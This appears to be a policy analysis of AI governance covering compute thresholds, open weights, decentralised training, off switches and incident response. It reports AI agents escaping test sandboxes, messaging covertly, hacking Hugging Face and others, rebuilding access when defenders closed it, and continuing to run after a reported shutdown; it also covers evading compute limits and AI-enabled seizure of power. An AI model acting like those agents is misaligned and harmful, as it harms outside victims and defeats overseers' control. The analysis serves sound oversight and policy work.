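The five developments in the top row all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Those in the bottom row mostly depend on decisions that companies and governments can later change. Hardware is in between, although Barnett also says that widespread proliferation of chips might be effectively irreversible.

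These ratings are one researcher's judgment and come without probabilities. Barnett also admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or what a model will be able to do before it is trained. He concludes that governments should act early. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to tell a government how much it would lose by waiting a year, and a government reluctant to act can use that as a reason to wait.

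### How a training threshold erodes

A compute threshold becomes less useful as researchers find ways to train equally good models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes *C* operations to train now and the yearly factor is *g*, an equally capable model will take

*C*/*g*^*t*

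operations after *t* years.

Suppose governments ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a catastrophically dangerous model would take at least 10²⁷ operations to train today. The limit then has a tenfold margin of safety. If the number of operations needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, the margin lasts about two years and one month, but at a factor of 60 it lasts less than seven months. Governments could gain the same amount of time again by lowering the limit to 10²⁵, but each reduction would catch more harmless projects and require inspectors to watch smaller sites.

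The number of chips falls in the same way. This table starts with a model that takes 100,000 chips to train, and assumes that the chips don't improve and that the training run always takes the same time:

| Years from now | Chips needed if efficiency improves 3 times a year | Chips needed if it improves 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 28 |
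| 3 | 3,700 | Less than one |
| 5 | 410 | Less than one |

The faster rate seems unlikely to last three years, since that would mean a 216,000-fold improvement. Even at the slower rate, in five years a model that now needs one of the world's largest clusters would need only a few hundred chips. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough.

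This is why his plan restricts research as well as training. He expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. Few people can meaningfully advance the frontier now, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret project unnoticed. However, limits on human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves. The limits would also have to allow safety research, because a slowdown without it does no good in Gan's model.

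### Open weights

Nobody can recall published weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. But large-scale use still depends on specialised chips, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that a government can act on the data centres that house them.

Serving Kimi K3 to many users at once takes a lot of hardware. One user reported on Moonshot AI's page for the model that 16 chips handled 54 requests at once, producing about 147 tokens (pieces of words) per second in total. With that set-up, a million simultaneous requests would take about 300,000 chips. A large provider with newer chips and careful tuning would need far fewer, but still enough to be very visible.

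A government could therefore end most public use of an open-weight model by ordering the big providers within its reach to stop serving it. This would be enough if the harm depended on mass use, as when a model manipulates millions of customers, but not if a single copy could help someone design a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers. A model that automated AI research would be especially hard to contain, because a private operator could use it to find better training methods, which would also weaken the compute threshold.

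Open-weight developers are also spread over several countries. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, that the French company had published the model on Hugging Face. In the summer, US officials debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

A ban by the United States alone would have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, but not Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months ahead of Ergo by Raschka's measure. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the model was only 64 days behind the best proprietary model.

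Regulators could instead judge each release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that would exceed the closed frontier, and only light checks for those well below it. This would place little burden on most current releases. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up. A regulator that compares each model only with the previous one could approve, over ten releases, a total increase in risk that it would have refused in a single release, and it could not recall any of the released models.

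Developers often publish their methods along with their models. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot released a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure with Kimi K3's weights. Other developers can use these to train their own models, so they would still have part of what Moonshot had learned even after an order to shut down every copy of Kimi K3.

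### Many data centres in many countries

No single data centre holds much of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the total at the equivalent of about 15.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. The largest data centres each held the equivalent of about 300,000, or less than 2%. Even so, Barnett thinks tracking is feasible, because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large sites and most chips are in the United States. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

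Developers can also train one model across several sites. Kryś and colleagues call this *distributed* training when a central organisation coordinates the work, and *decentralised* training when many contributors take part without one. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. One reason to do this is that a single site may not be able to get enough electricity. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build larger single sites first. One order to the company would still stop such a run at every site.

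A developer could hide a large run by renting chips from several cloud companies and giving each one part of the job. If four providers each carried out 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the whole run would exceed a limit of 10²⁶, but each provider would see only a part that fell below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this "compute structuring" to splitting up payments to avoid money-laundering checks.

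Providers could catch the developer by sharing information, but the signs are hard to detect. Contributors on several continents trained the model INTELLECT-1 together, exchanging results only once every 38 minutes. Splitting the work also reduces performance only modestly. According to Epoch AI, going from one group of chips to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5.

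A government that complies with a ban still has to convince rival states that it has no hidden chips, perhaps in military data centres that it doesn't want foreigners to enter. States that expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Barnett finds some encouragement in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust of each other.

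Barnett wants new chips to report their location and to stop working if someone disables that function. He also suggests that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent computing power remotely. Many people could then use AI while the chips stayed in a few large data centres that inspectors could watch.

That arrangement would make a shutdown easier, but it would also make everyone else dependent on the owners of those data centres. A newspaper or opposition party that owns two servers can keep using an open-weight model after a government has put pressure on the cloud companies. If it can only rent servers, it loses the model along with everybody else. Barnett wants to prevent this independent use, which is part of what makes dispersed control useful against capture.

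### Training over the internet

Decentralised training would leave no company to receive a shutdown order. The main technical obstacle has been communication, because chips in a data centre exchange results constantly through very fast connections. Epoch AI calculated that training a model with 671 billion weights over ordinary home connections would take 5,000 years with the simplest method. Newer methods let each participant run up to 500 training steps before sharing anything, and then compress what it sends.

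Two projects in 2026 showed that this can work on a moderate scale. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model of the same name, with 72 billion weights, trained by participants who needed nobody's permission to join. The paper reports results close to those of centrally trained models of similar size, though the models differed in their training data and methods. The company Pluralis Research trained a smaller model, with 8.6 billion weights, on 330 mostly consumer machines that joined and left over 40 days. *Agora* (2026) describes this system, in which each participant holds one slice of the model and nobody ever has all the weights.

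These runs use far less compute than frontier training runs. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. Pluralis used 500 billion tokens, so its run took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/19,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade because the networks would struggle to attract enough hardware.

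But internet-trained models could weaken a shutdown without catching up with the frontier, because they only have to reach whatever level of ability is dangerous, and that level doesn't move. If their compute kept growing 20 times a year and efficiency improved at the low estimate of 3 times a year, the combined gain would be 60-fold each year. A thousandfold gap would then close in about 1.7 years. By that calculation, internet-trained models would be about as capable as Grok 4 in the second half of 2027, though the frontier would be far ahead by then.

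The estimate favours decentralised training, because it ignores the performance lost through slow connections and assumes that recent growth will last. It still helps explain why experts seem to disagree. Kryś and colleagues expect the big companies to keep their lead and export controls to stay relevant. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training continues to scale, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs within a decade. Large companies could keep the best models while weaker but still dangerous ones moved out of governments' reach.

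### The "No-Off Problem"

Alexander Long of Pluralis named this difficulty in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). The paper describes a hypothetical network whose participants contribute chips in return for a share of the model. The model would keep running as long as enough of them stayed online. To stop it, they would all have to withdraw within a short time and give up their earnings, and newcomers would have to refrain from replacing them. A sufficiently persuasive model might recruit participants itself.

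Outsiders might still be able to ruin a training run by joining it and deliberately contributing bad results. This would work only if the network checked contributions no more than occasionally. If it could easily verify all of them, Long thinks physically disrupting the communication infrastructure might be the only option left. Sabotaging training also would not stop a finished model that was already answering requests.

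Long nevertheless concludes that decentralisation lowers the overall risk from frontier AI. *Position Paper*, an abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, also claims that decentralisation "reduces rather than increases Frontier Risk". Long expects everyone to know what data and methods went into the model, which would make hidden loyalties harder to plant. Participants would have to agree before anyone could retrain it for harmful purposes. Developers would also have less reason to race, because by pooling their chips they could build a better model than any of them could alone.

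Much of this depends on things that did not exist when Long wrote. Preventing private retraining requires that nobody can extract the model's weights, and Long left the technical design for later work. *Agora* is a step towards such a design, but at a very small scale. Racing would end only if the shared network outgrew every company. To support that hope, Long compared the roughly 17 gigawatts of electricity that Bitcoin miners used on average in 2022 with the 0.24 gigawatts that 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw. Epoch AI compared hardware costs instead, and found that the money tied up in Bitcoin's network would pay for about one gigawatt of AI data centres, which is the size of sites that several companies are already building.

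Long also works for a company that builds such networks, and he calls the No-Off Problem the networks' most significant long-term risk. He doesn't calculate how that risk compares with the benefits. A reader who worries mainly about a few companies controlling AI may accept his conclusion, but it is unlikely to reassure someone who thinks people may one day urgently need to stop a model.

### An international off switch or wider access

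MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance calls for an international "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere and check that they have stopped. MIRI expects humanity will then need to use it for a long halt. It rejects light regulation, a US race for dominance and mutual threats of sabotage because it thinks each carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The off switch could take years to build, so MIRI wants governments to start before they agree on whether a halt is necessary.

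A government can doubt the danger and still want the ability to halt AI development, which makes the proposal easier to support. But algorithmic progress weakens that ability over time by reducing the compute needed to build dangerous systems. If governments wait for an emergency before limiting research, the compute threshold may no longer work when they need it, but limiting research now would begin part of a halt they have not agreed to.

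The opposing argument is that wide access to AI helps society defend itself. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) says that openness supports safety research and asks how anyone could trust one group to govern the technology. Kryś and colleagues add that cheap, collectively owned models could protect individuals and countries from losing economic and political power. With wide access, more people could also look for weaknesses and repair them. When Anthropic switched off its two newest models in June, people defending computer systems lost access to them, as did attackers.

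MIRI replies that defence can't keep up in every field, because AI could make biological weapons easier to produce than to defend against. This is a good answer for biology, where a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. It is less convincing for software, where a company can send a fix to millions of machines within hours, even if some owners are slow to install it. Wide access may therefore strengthen defence against hacking and weaken it against engineered diseases, and the same general-purpose model could help with both. MIRI also argues that wide access does nothing to help people keep control of AI systems that pursue their own goals.

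A delay before an open model's release could preserve some of the defensive benefit. If defenders had used the best proprietary model to find and repair software flaws during the 64 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, attackers with the open model would have had fewer flaws to exploit. Defenders need much longer than 64 days to prepare for a new disease.

MIRI acknowledges that an off switch would put fewer parties in control of AI. It thinks the risk of lasting authoritarian rule would be relatively low if many countries built the switch together, and greater if one country had already gained a decisive advantage. Although the power to stop projects is narrower than the power to build them, a country that could stop everyone else's projects and exempt its own would have a monopoly.

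### Whether published weights or concentrated power are harder to undo

Barnett's table rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse and the influence of AI companies as reversible, which seems to favour keeping weights closed. But by influence he means lobbying and propaganda against restraint, and he gives no rating for a coup or a permanent dictatorship, the outcomes most supporters of dispersal fear.

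Published model weights remain available indefinitely, but they may become less dangerous as newer models surpass them. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and its weights can still be downloaded, yet governments have little reason to contain a model so far behind the newest ones. Defenders can prepare for what an old model can do, although users can still retrain it or give it better tools. But if a model helped someone create a contagious disease that had no treatment, the release of a better model a few months later would make no difference.

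Concentrated power tends to become harder to undo over time. While courts and elections still work, a legislature can break up a company or open its models to competitors. Even after a dictatorship takes hold, people inside it can turn against it. Portuguese army officers did so in April 1974, ending a regime that had begun with a coup in 1926. A ruler who replaced officers with loyal machines would not face that danger, so an AI-enabled dictatorship might last much longer than earlier ones.

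Publishing a model's weights is therefore less risky than withholding them when the model adds little to what people can already do, and it gives people an alternative to the leading companies. But if a model could cause a catastrophe while running on a few chips, publishing its weights could be as permanent as the worst dictatorship, and one developer's mistake would be enough to make them public.

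When the danger is unclear, waiting to publish a model's weights has an advantage, because a developer can still publish them later but can't withdraw them once they are public. But whoever holds the weights decides whether to publish them. A company or government using its model to seize power would be the least likely to do so, so the public can't count on later publication unless someone else can force the holder to share the model.

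## Who acts when an AI incident must be contained in hours or days

OpenAI ran the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and needed nobody's consent to switch them off. But 22 days passed between a security alert at OpenAI on 27 June and when its staff began stopping the test runs for good. A party that controls a model alone can stop it quickly, but only after noticing the problem, understanding it and deciding to act.

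A response to an incident has six steps, which call for different kinds of coordination:

| Step | What has to happen | What it mostly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone notices that a system is doing harm | Many local observers |
| Attribute | Someone connects the harm to a particular model and operator | Shared rules for exchanging evidence |
| Decide | Someone judges that the danger justifies a stop | One person with clear authority at each operator |
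| Cut off | The operator stops the model, and victims close the way in | One authority for a closed model, many for published weights |
| Notify | Victims, other operators and officials learn what happened | Shared rules on whom to tell and how soon |
| Repair | Owners replace stolen passwords and rebuild machines | Many local teams |

Only the decision clearly benefits from having one person in charge, and each company could have its own rather than sharing one across the industry. Victims know their own systems best, so they are usually better placed than a distant authority to spot a break-in and clean up afterwards. Attribution and notification involve organisations that don't take orders from one another, and these two steps delayed the response to the Hugging Face attack by a week.

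### How two companies traced one attack

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an AI agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI later wrote that its incident-response leaders had not understood at that point how significant the agents' messages to one another were. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

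The attackers first ran commands on Hugging Face's production machines on Saturday 11 July, at 16:07 UTC. The last action Hugging Face recovered came 46 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, according to the company's timeline as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). By then its security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

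Hugging Face noticed the attack through its own monitoring, in which a language model helps sort real threats from daily noise. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the discovery only to "earlier this week". Several of its security tools produced alerts during the attack, but noze reports that these had too low a priority. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to page someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

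Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but couldn't stop them from trying again. The agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. The company's response may not be the only reason the attack ended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 700 agents took part, and that many of their runs ended early on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not explain.

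For a week after the attack, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that they were dealing with the same incident. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data. On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, about agents interfering with OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By then the agents had extended their control over OpenAI's systems.

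On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved, and called Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords because it knew an attacker had taken them. Its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the answer, and they only needed to share what they had found. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, but six days later it found another version still running.

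Most of these times come from the companies. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so METR could not confirm who decided what, or when. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, but did not say when. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, could not establish whether or when the FBI had learned of it.

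Repair depended on having a choice of models. Hugging Face's responders first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but Forlini reports that these models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated it as hacking. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says this let it do in hours what would usually take days. The defenders needed an open model to respond to an attack by a closed one, although a world with only a few closed models might have had fewer attackers.

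### Attacks that nobody noticed for months

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day after finding signs that its models had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three cases in which the models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had both believed that the models had no internet access.

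Anthropic notified the three victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

In these cases, the models kept running because nobody knew there was anything to stop, not because anyone had to wait for permission. Anthropic could have ended a run at any time, and the owner of each system could have blocked it. More observers would have helped only if at least one of them had looked in the right place. One automatic defence did work. After a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, PyPI's own security systems removed it in about an hour, but 15 computers had already run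 it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reacted much faster to an incident of its own. It had deliberately given agents internet access for a hacking test. From 25 July, some of them acted against real people and organisations, and one tried to get malicious code into a public software project. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* states that staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of it.

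AISI could act this quickly because it ran the tests, watched the network and had the authority to stop everything. But the agents had already been acting for up to three days, because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. In the meantime, a volunteer maintainer of the software project had refused the malicious code despite pressure from fake accounts the agent had created. AISI reported the incident to the software platform GitHub, which suspended the agent's account, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

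| Incident | Who noticed | Who could stop the models | How long it took | When those affected learned the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Both companies, separately | OpenAI | 22 days from the alert of 27 June; 5 hours 34 minutes from that of 19 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic, in a later review | Anthropic | Up to about three months before anyone knew | 27 July, for the two it could reach |
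| AISI's test | AISI, three days after the first action | AISI | Within an hour of the alert | Before 4 August for GitHub; AISI's announcement gives no exact date |

In all three incidents, one organisation could stop the models. Response times differed almost entirely because of how soon that organisation noticed and whether it took the warning seriously. However, none of the models had published weights. If Hugging Face's attacker had been running a downloaded model on rented machines, matching the passwords would not have led to a company that could switch it off.

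Shared rules would have helped with the steps between organisations. A rule might require each developer to keep a staffed contact point and compare a victim's evidence with its own records within a day. If Hugging Face had sent its evidence to the main developers on 13 July, OpenAI might have recognised its own server's name in it on 14 July instead of making the connection on 20 July. This assumes Hugging Face had found the name by then, which isn't clear.

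Companies may also need outsiders to establish why an incident happened. In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. By September, it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. The Decoder reported that METR has urged companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst in depth.

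### The Bitcoin split of March 2013

Bitcoin, a digital currency that nobody commands, faced an emergency. Thousands of computers keep copies of its payment record. "Miners" compete to add new blocks of payments to it and earn bitcoins when they succeed. If the record splits into two branches, each computer follows the valid branch that took the most computing work to produce.

On 11 March 2013, a miner using version 0.8 of the Bitcoin software, then new, produced a block that many computers running older versions could not process. Computers running 0.8 accepted it, so the record split into two branches. Miners with about 60% of the computing power were on the new branch, so the split would not have resolved by itself. People could in principle spend the same money once on each branch.

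Developers spotted the problem quickly and discussed it in an online chat. Computers with the new software, version 0.8, could accept either branch, but those with the old software could accept only one, so the fastest way to reunite the network was for enough miners to go back to the old version. The operators of two large mining pools, BTC Guild and Slush, did so, though they lost the income from blocks they had already mined. Exchanges suspended deposits. Several hours later, 24 blocks after the split, the old branch overtook the new one, and computers running version 0.8 switched to it automatically. In the meantime, someone had spent about $10,000 twice, apparently as an experiment.

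A rule that everyone had accepted in advance completed the repair, so no one had to persuade thousands of computer owners to switch. But the rule didn't settle which version of the software miners should use. A few developers recommended a version, and a few pool operators had enough computing power to make it prevail. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2015) therefore argued in *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork* that centralised decision-making had saved the day. The developers' post-mortem, *BIP 50* (2013), also noted that the right people happened to be online. The split would probably have lasted longer if the same computing power had been spread across thousands of small miners, or if BTC Guild's operator had been asleep.

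The miners also had a strong reason to cooperate, because their bitcoins would be worth much less if people stopped trusting the currency. BTC Guild and Slush gave up some income for one night, but they didn't have to let a competitor overtake them. AI companies have a similar interest in avoiding a disaster that would discredit all of them, yet a company that stops its model may lose customers to a rival.

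### The Conficker worm

The campaign against Conficker, a worm that spread by itself between Windows computers, lasted much longer. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it exploited on 23 October 2008, but many owners hadn't installed the fix when the worm appeared in late November. Every day, infected machines generated a list of 250 internet addresses and checked them for instructions. The worm's creators needed to register only one of those addresses to control millions of computers.

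Researchers worked out how the worm chose its addresses and began registering them first. On 12 February 2009, nearly three months after the worm appeared, Microsoft announced a coalition of security companies, researchers and internet registries, which became the Conficker Working Group. No member could give orders to the rest. The group relied on each registry's power to block names in its own part of the address system, such as ".org" or ".uk", without anyone else's permission.

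In early March the creators released a version that, from 1 April, would generate 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 of these registries. In less than four weeks the group persuaded registries around the world to block or monitor the addresses. 1 April passed quietly, but the new version also let infected machines share updates directly with one another. About a week later the creators used this route to install software that sent spam and sold fake antivirus protection.

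The group's own review, *Conficker Working Group: Lessons Learned* (2010), said its biggest success was keeping the creators from using the addresses to control the infected machines, and its biggest failure was not getting those machines cleaned. Millions of computers were still infected more than a year later. The group could see many of them requesting instructions and could warn internet providers, but it had no authority to make the owners install a fix.

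Shutting down an open-weight model would involve a similar split. The large companies that serve the model resemble the registries, because someone can list them, contact them and ask each to act within its own systems. People with private copies resemble the owners of infected computers, except that someone using the model for an attack would want to keep it, while many of those owners would have been glad to remove the worm.

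### Federal and unitary countries in the pandemic

Covid-19 tested central command on a much larger scale. In a unitary country the national government can overrule regional ones, while in a federal country the regions have their own powers, often over schools and hospitals. In *Government Capacity, Societal Trust or Party Preferences* (2022), Dimiter Toshkov, Brendan Carroll and Kutsal Yesilkagit compared how quickly about thirty European countries closed schools, imposed lockdowns and took other measures in early 2020. They used survival analysis, a statistical method for studying how long something takes to happen, and included other differences between the countries in their models.

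More centralised countries acted faster. But so did countries with less effective governments, less freedom and less trust between people, which makes it hard to credit centralisation alone. Toshkov and colleagues suggest that governments with good reputations may have been overconfident, while others acted early because they doubted they could cope. The virus also reached countries at different times, and governments copied their neighbours. Europe has only a handful of federations, so comparisons there between federal and unitary countries depend heavily on those few cases.

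Austria, a federation, told people to stay at home from 16 March 2020, a week before the British government did, though the British government had the power to act for all of England. In 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry cited modelling that a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of the first wave's total. The estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, but it gives an idea of how many people can die when a single government is slow to be convinced.

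Toshkov and colleagues measured only the speed of responses, not their success. *Assessing COVID-19 Pandemic Policies and Behaviours* (Bollyky and colleagues, 2023) compared deaths across the US states, which made many of their own decisions. From January 2020 to July 2022, after adjustment for age and existing illness, the death rate ranged from 147 per 100,000 people in Hawaii to 581 in Arizona. Governors' decisions explain only part of this gap, because states with less poverty, more education and more trust did better, and Hawaii is a chain of islands. The range fits the idea that local control can keep one bad decision from affecting everybody, although infections also crossed state borders.

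### One commander or many observers

These cases support the claim that a single decision-maker acts faster than a group once convinced. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert, and Anthropic's newest models went offline the day the US government's order arrived in June. The Conficker Working Group needed weeks to coordinate the registries. But response time also includes the time before anyone is convinced, which in each of the AI incidents was much longer than the time taken to carry out the decision.

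Suppose that an observer has a 10% chance each day of noticing a dangerous system. One observer would take an average of 10 days to notice it. Five such observers, working independently, would take an average of 2.4 days before at least one noticed. If the five then spent two days agreeing on a response, they would act after an average of 4.4 days, while a lone commander with the same 10% chance who needed an hour to act would take an average of 10 days and an hour. A commander with a 50% daily chance of noticing would act sooner than the group, after an average of two days and an hour.

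The five observers could cut their own time from 4.4 days to about 2.4 days and an hour by reporting to one person who can order a stop. But that person has to believe them, and may learn to ignore them because independent observers also raise more false alarms. At OpenAI, the 27 June alert reached people who could have recommended a stop, but they misjudged it.

Others could still defend themselves despite that misjudgement. Hugging Face could protect its servers without asking OpenAI, PyPI could remove a package, and a volunteer could refuse a piece of code. Each controlled what entered their own systems, and none could stop anyone else from responding. Such dispersal strengthens detection and local defence without giving anyone a veto over a shutdown. A single authority that also controlled these defences would have spread its mistake to all of them, and it might keep its emergency powers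 after the emergency ended.

But local defences only limit the damage. As long as the agents were running, they could look for another way into Hugging Face or move on to another target. OpenAI could end every run at once, which was valuable. Five companies would have done worse if they all had to agree before anyone could stop the agents.

### When an agreed rule can replace a commander

OpenAI has now set some rules in advance for when to pause an activity. Its most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and it is building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers. The tests on 27 June continued because nobody had shown that a stop was necessary, which the new rule does not require. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day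 before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though it is easier to catch an attack after studying it.

A rule like this works well for tests because a mistaken pause wastes only a few hours of computing. It would be much harder to apply to a model that hospitals and banks were using, because pausing it by mistake could cause an emergency. For those systems, a rule could start with a smaller step, such as blocking the agents that triggered the alert, and leave the decision to shut down completely to a person.

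Companies can rely on an agreed rule instead of a commander only if they can all tell when the rule applies. Anyone running Bitcoin's software could see the two branches, and the Conficker researchers could give each registry a list of the addresses to block. In July 2026, by contrast, only OpenAI had the full records of what its agents were doing. A rule requiring all developers to stop a model that attacks outsiders would not have helped until OpenAI knew that its model had done so. The company would have to share some of that information automatically, for example by having alerts also go to an outside evaluator.

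The parties whose cooperation is essential must also be few enough to reach, and willing or obliged to comply. Two mining pools could reverse the Bitcoin split in a night, and about a hundred registries could act in a month, but millions of computer owners never acted. Developers of closed models are few enough to reach. They could agree to stop any of their own models within an hour of a confirmed attack. This would be far easier than agreeing to slow down, because the company that stops is dealing with its own fault and its rivals give up nothing. The hotline that the United States and China are setting up could carry the warning between them.

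Rules work badly for events that nobody foresaw. Bitcoin's rule couldn't determine which version of the software miners should run, and in June OpenAI's staff saw agents passing messages to one another but had not agreed how to respond. OpenAI is now defining which kinds of behaviour its staff must escalate and who may pause the work. Some future incident will probably fit none of its categories, so someone on duty will need the authority to stop the models.

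## How the speed of AI progress changes both arguments

An incident rule takes weeks to write, and a treaty or a new agency usually takes years. Such delays matter more in a fast takeoff, which leaves little time to bargain. That is a reason to set up an authority beforehand. But a fast takeoff also makes any one organisation's lead more dangerous, which is a reason to keep power dispersed.

### What a month is worth

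Suppose that some useful measure of AI ability doubles every *d* months. Over *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

The same formula gives a developer's advantage over a rival who is *t* months behind.

| Ability doubles every | Advantage from a 3-month lead | Growth during 6 months of negotiation | Growth during 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
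| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 262,000 times |

Ability is unlikely to double every month for a year and a half, so the last figure only illustrates how quickly monthly doubling compounds. But even after six months at that rate, negotiators would be drafting terms for systems that had long been obsolete. In the slow case, they could negotiate for the same six months and the problem would have changed little.

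The figures in the column for a three-month lead, roughly what Raschka measured between the best closed and open models, hold only if the follower stays three months behind. If every developer sped up equally, a rival would reach each stage only a few weeks after the leader, and the leader's advantage would stay at about 1.8 times. A lead grows into dominance when the leader can speed up in a way the others can't, such as by using AI researchers it keeps to itself. Dispersal could then end without a merger, a law or any decision to centralise, because only one of five companies would have AI that mattered, even if all five stayed in business.

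### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AGI leads rapidly to superintelligence, the first project to build AGI will become a world government in practice unless others step in quickly. The project has to decide whose instructions its systems will ultimately obey, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. The board would then control a superintelligence that might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and keep anyone else from building a rival. The project could still choose to give power away.

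How likely this is depends on how fast the improvement is, how long it lasts and how well the project can manage without outsiders. If the project depends on outsiders, they have a chance to intervene even when progress is fast. A foreign supplier can cut off a project that must keep buying its chips, and Forethought thinks other countries might threaten war or withhold parts for making semiconductors until they received the model weights. It also thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up ruling, because its own government can watch it and take it over, although the government would then have the AI.

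In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls the combination of rapid progress and the power that intelligence brings a "perfect storm" for a surprise seizure of power. Speed matters because the checks on a ruler take time to work. Courts need a case to judge, and journalists need a source who has noticed something. They would have plenty of evidence to use if a plotter took three years to replace soldiers with machines, but a plotter who could do it in three weeks might finish before the first court hearing.

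In response, Forethought suggests making the first project an interim arrangement among several democratic governments, with a binding promise to renegotiate its rules after a set number of years, so that the governments would not have to design a permanent world constitution in a hurry. However, once the project could overpower everyone else, outsiders could not make it keep that promise, so the member governments would have to restrain one another from inside. Forethought offers these ideas tentatively, as features that a fast takeoff makes more desirable, not as its overall recommendation.

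### If institutions set the pace

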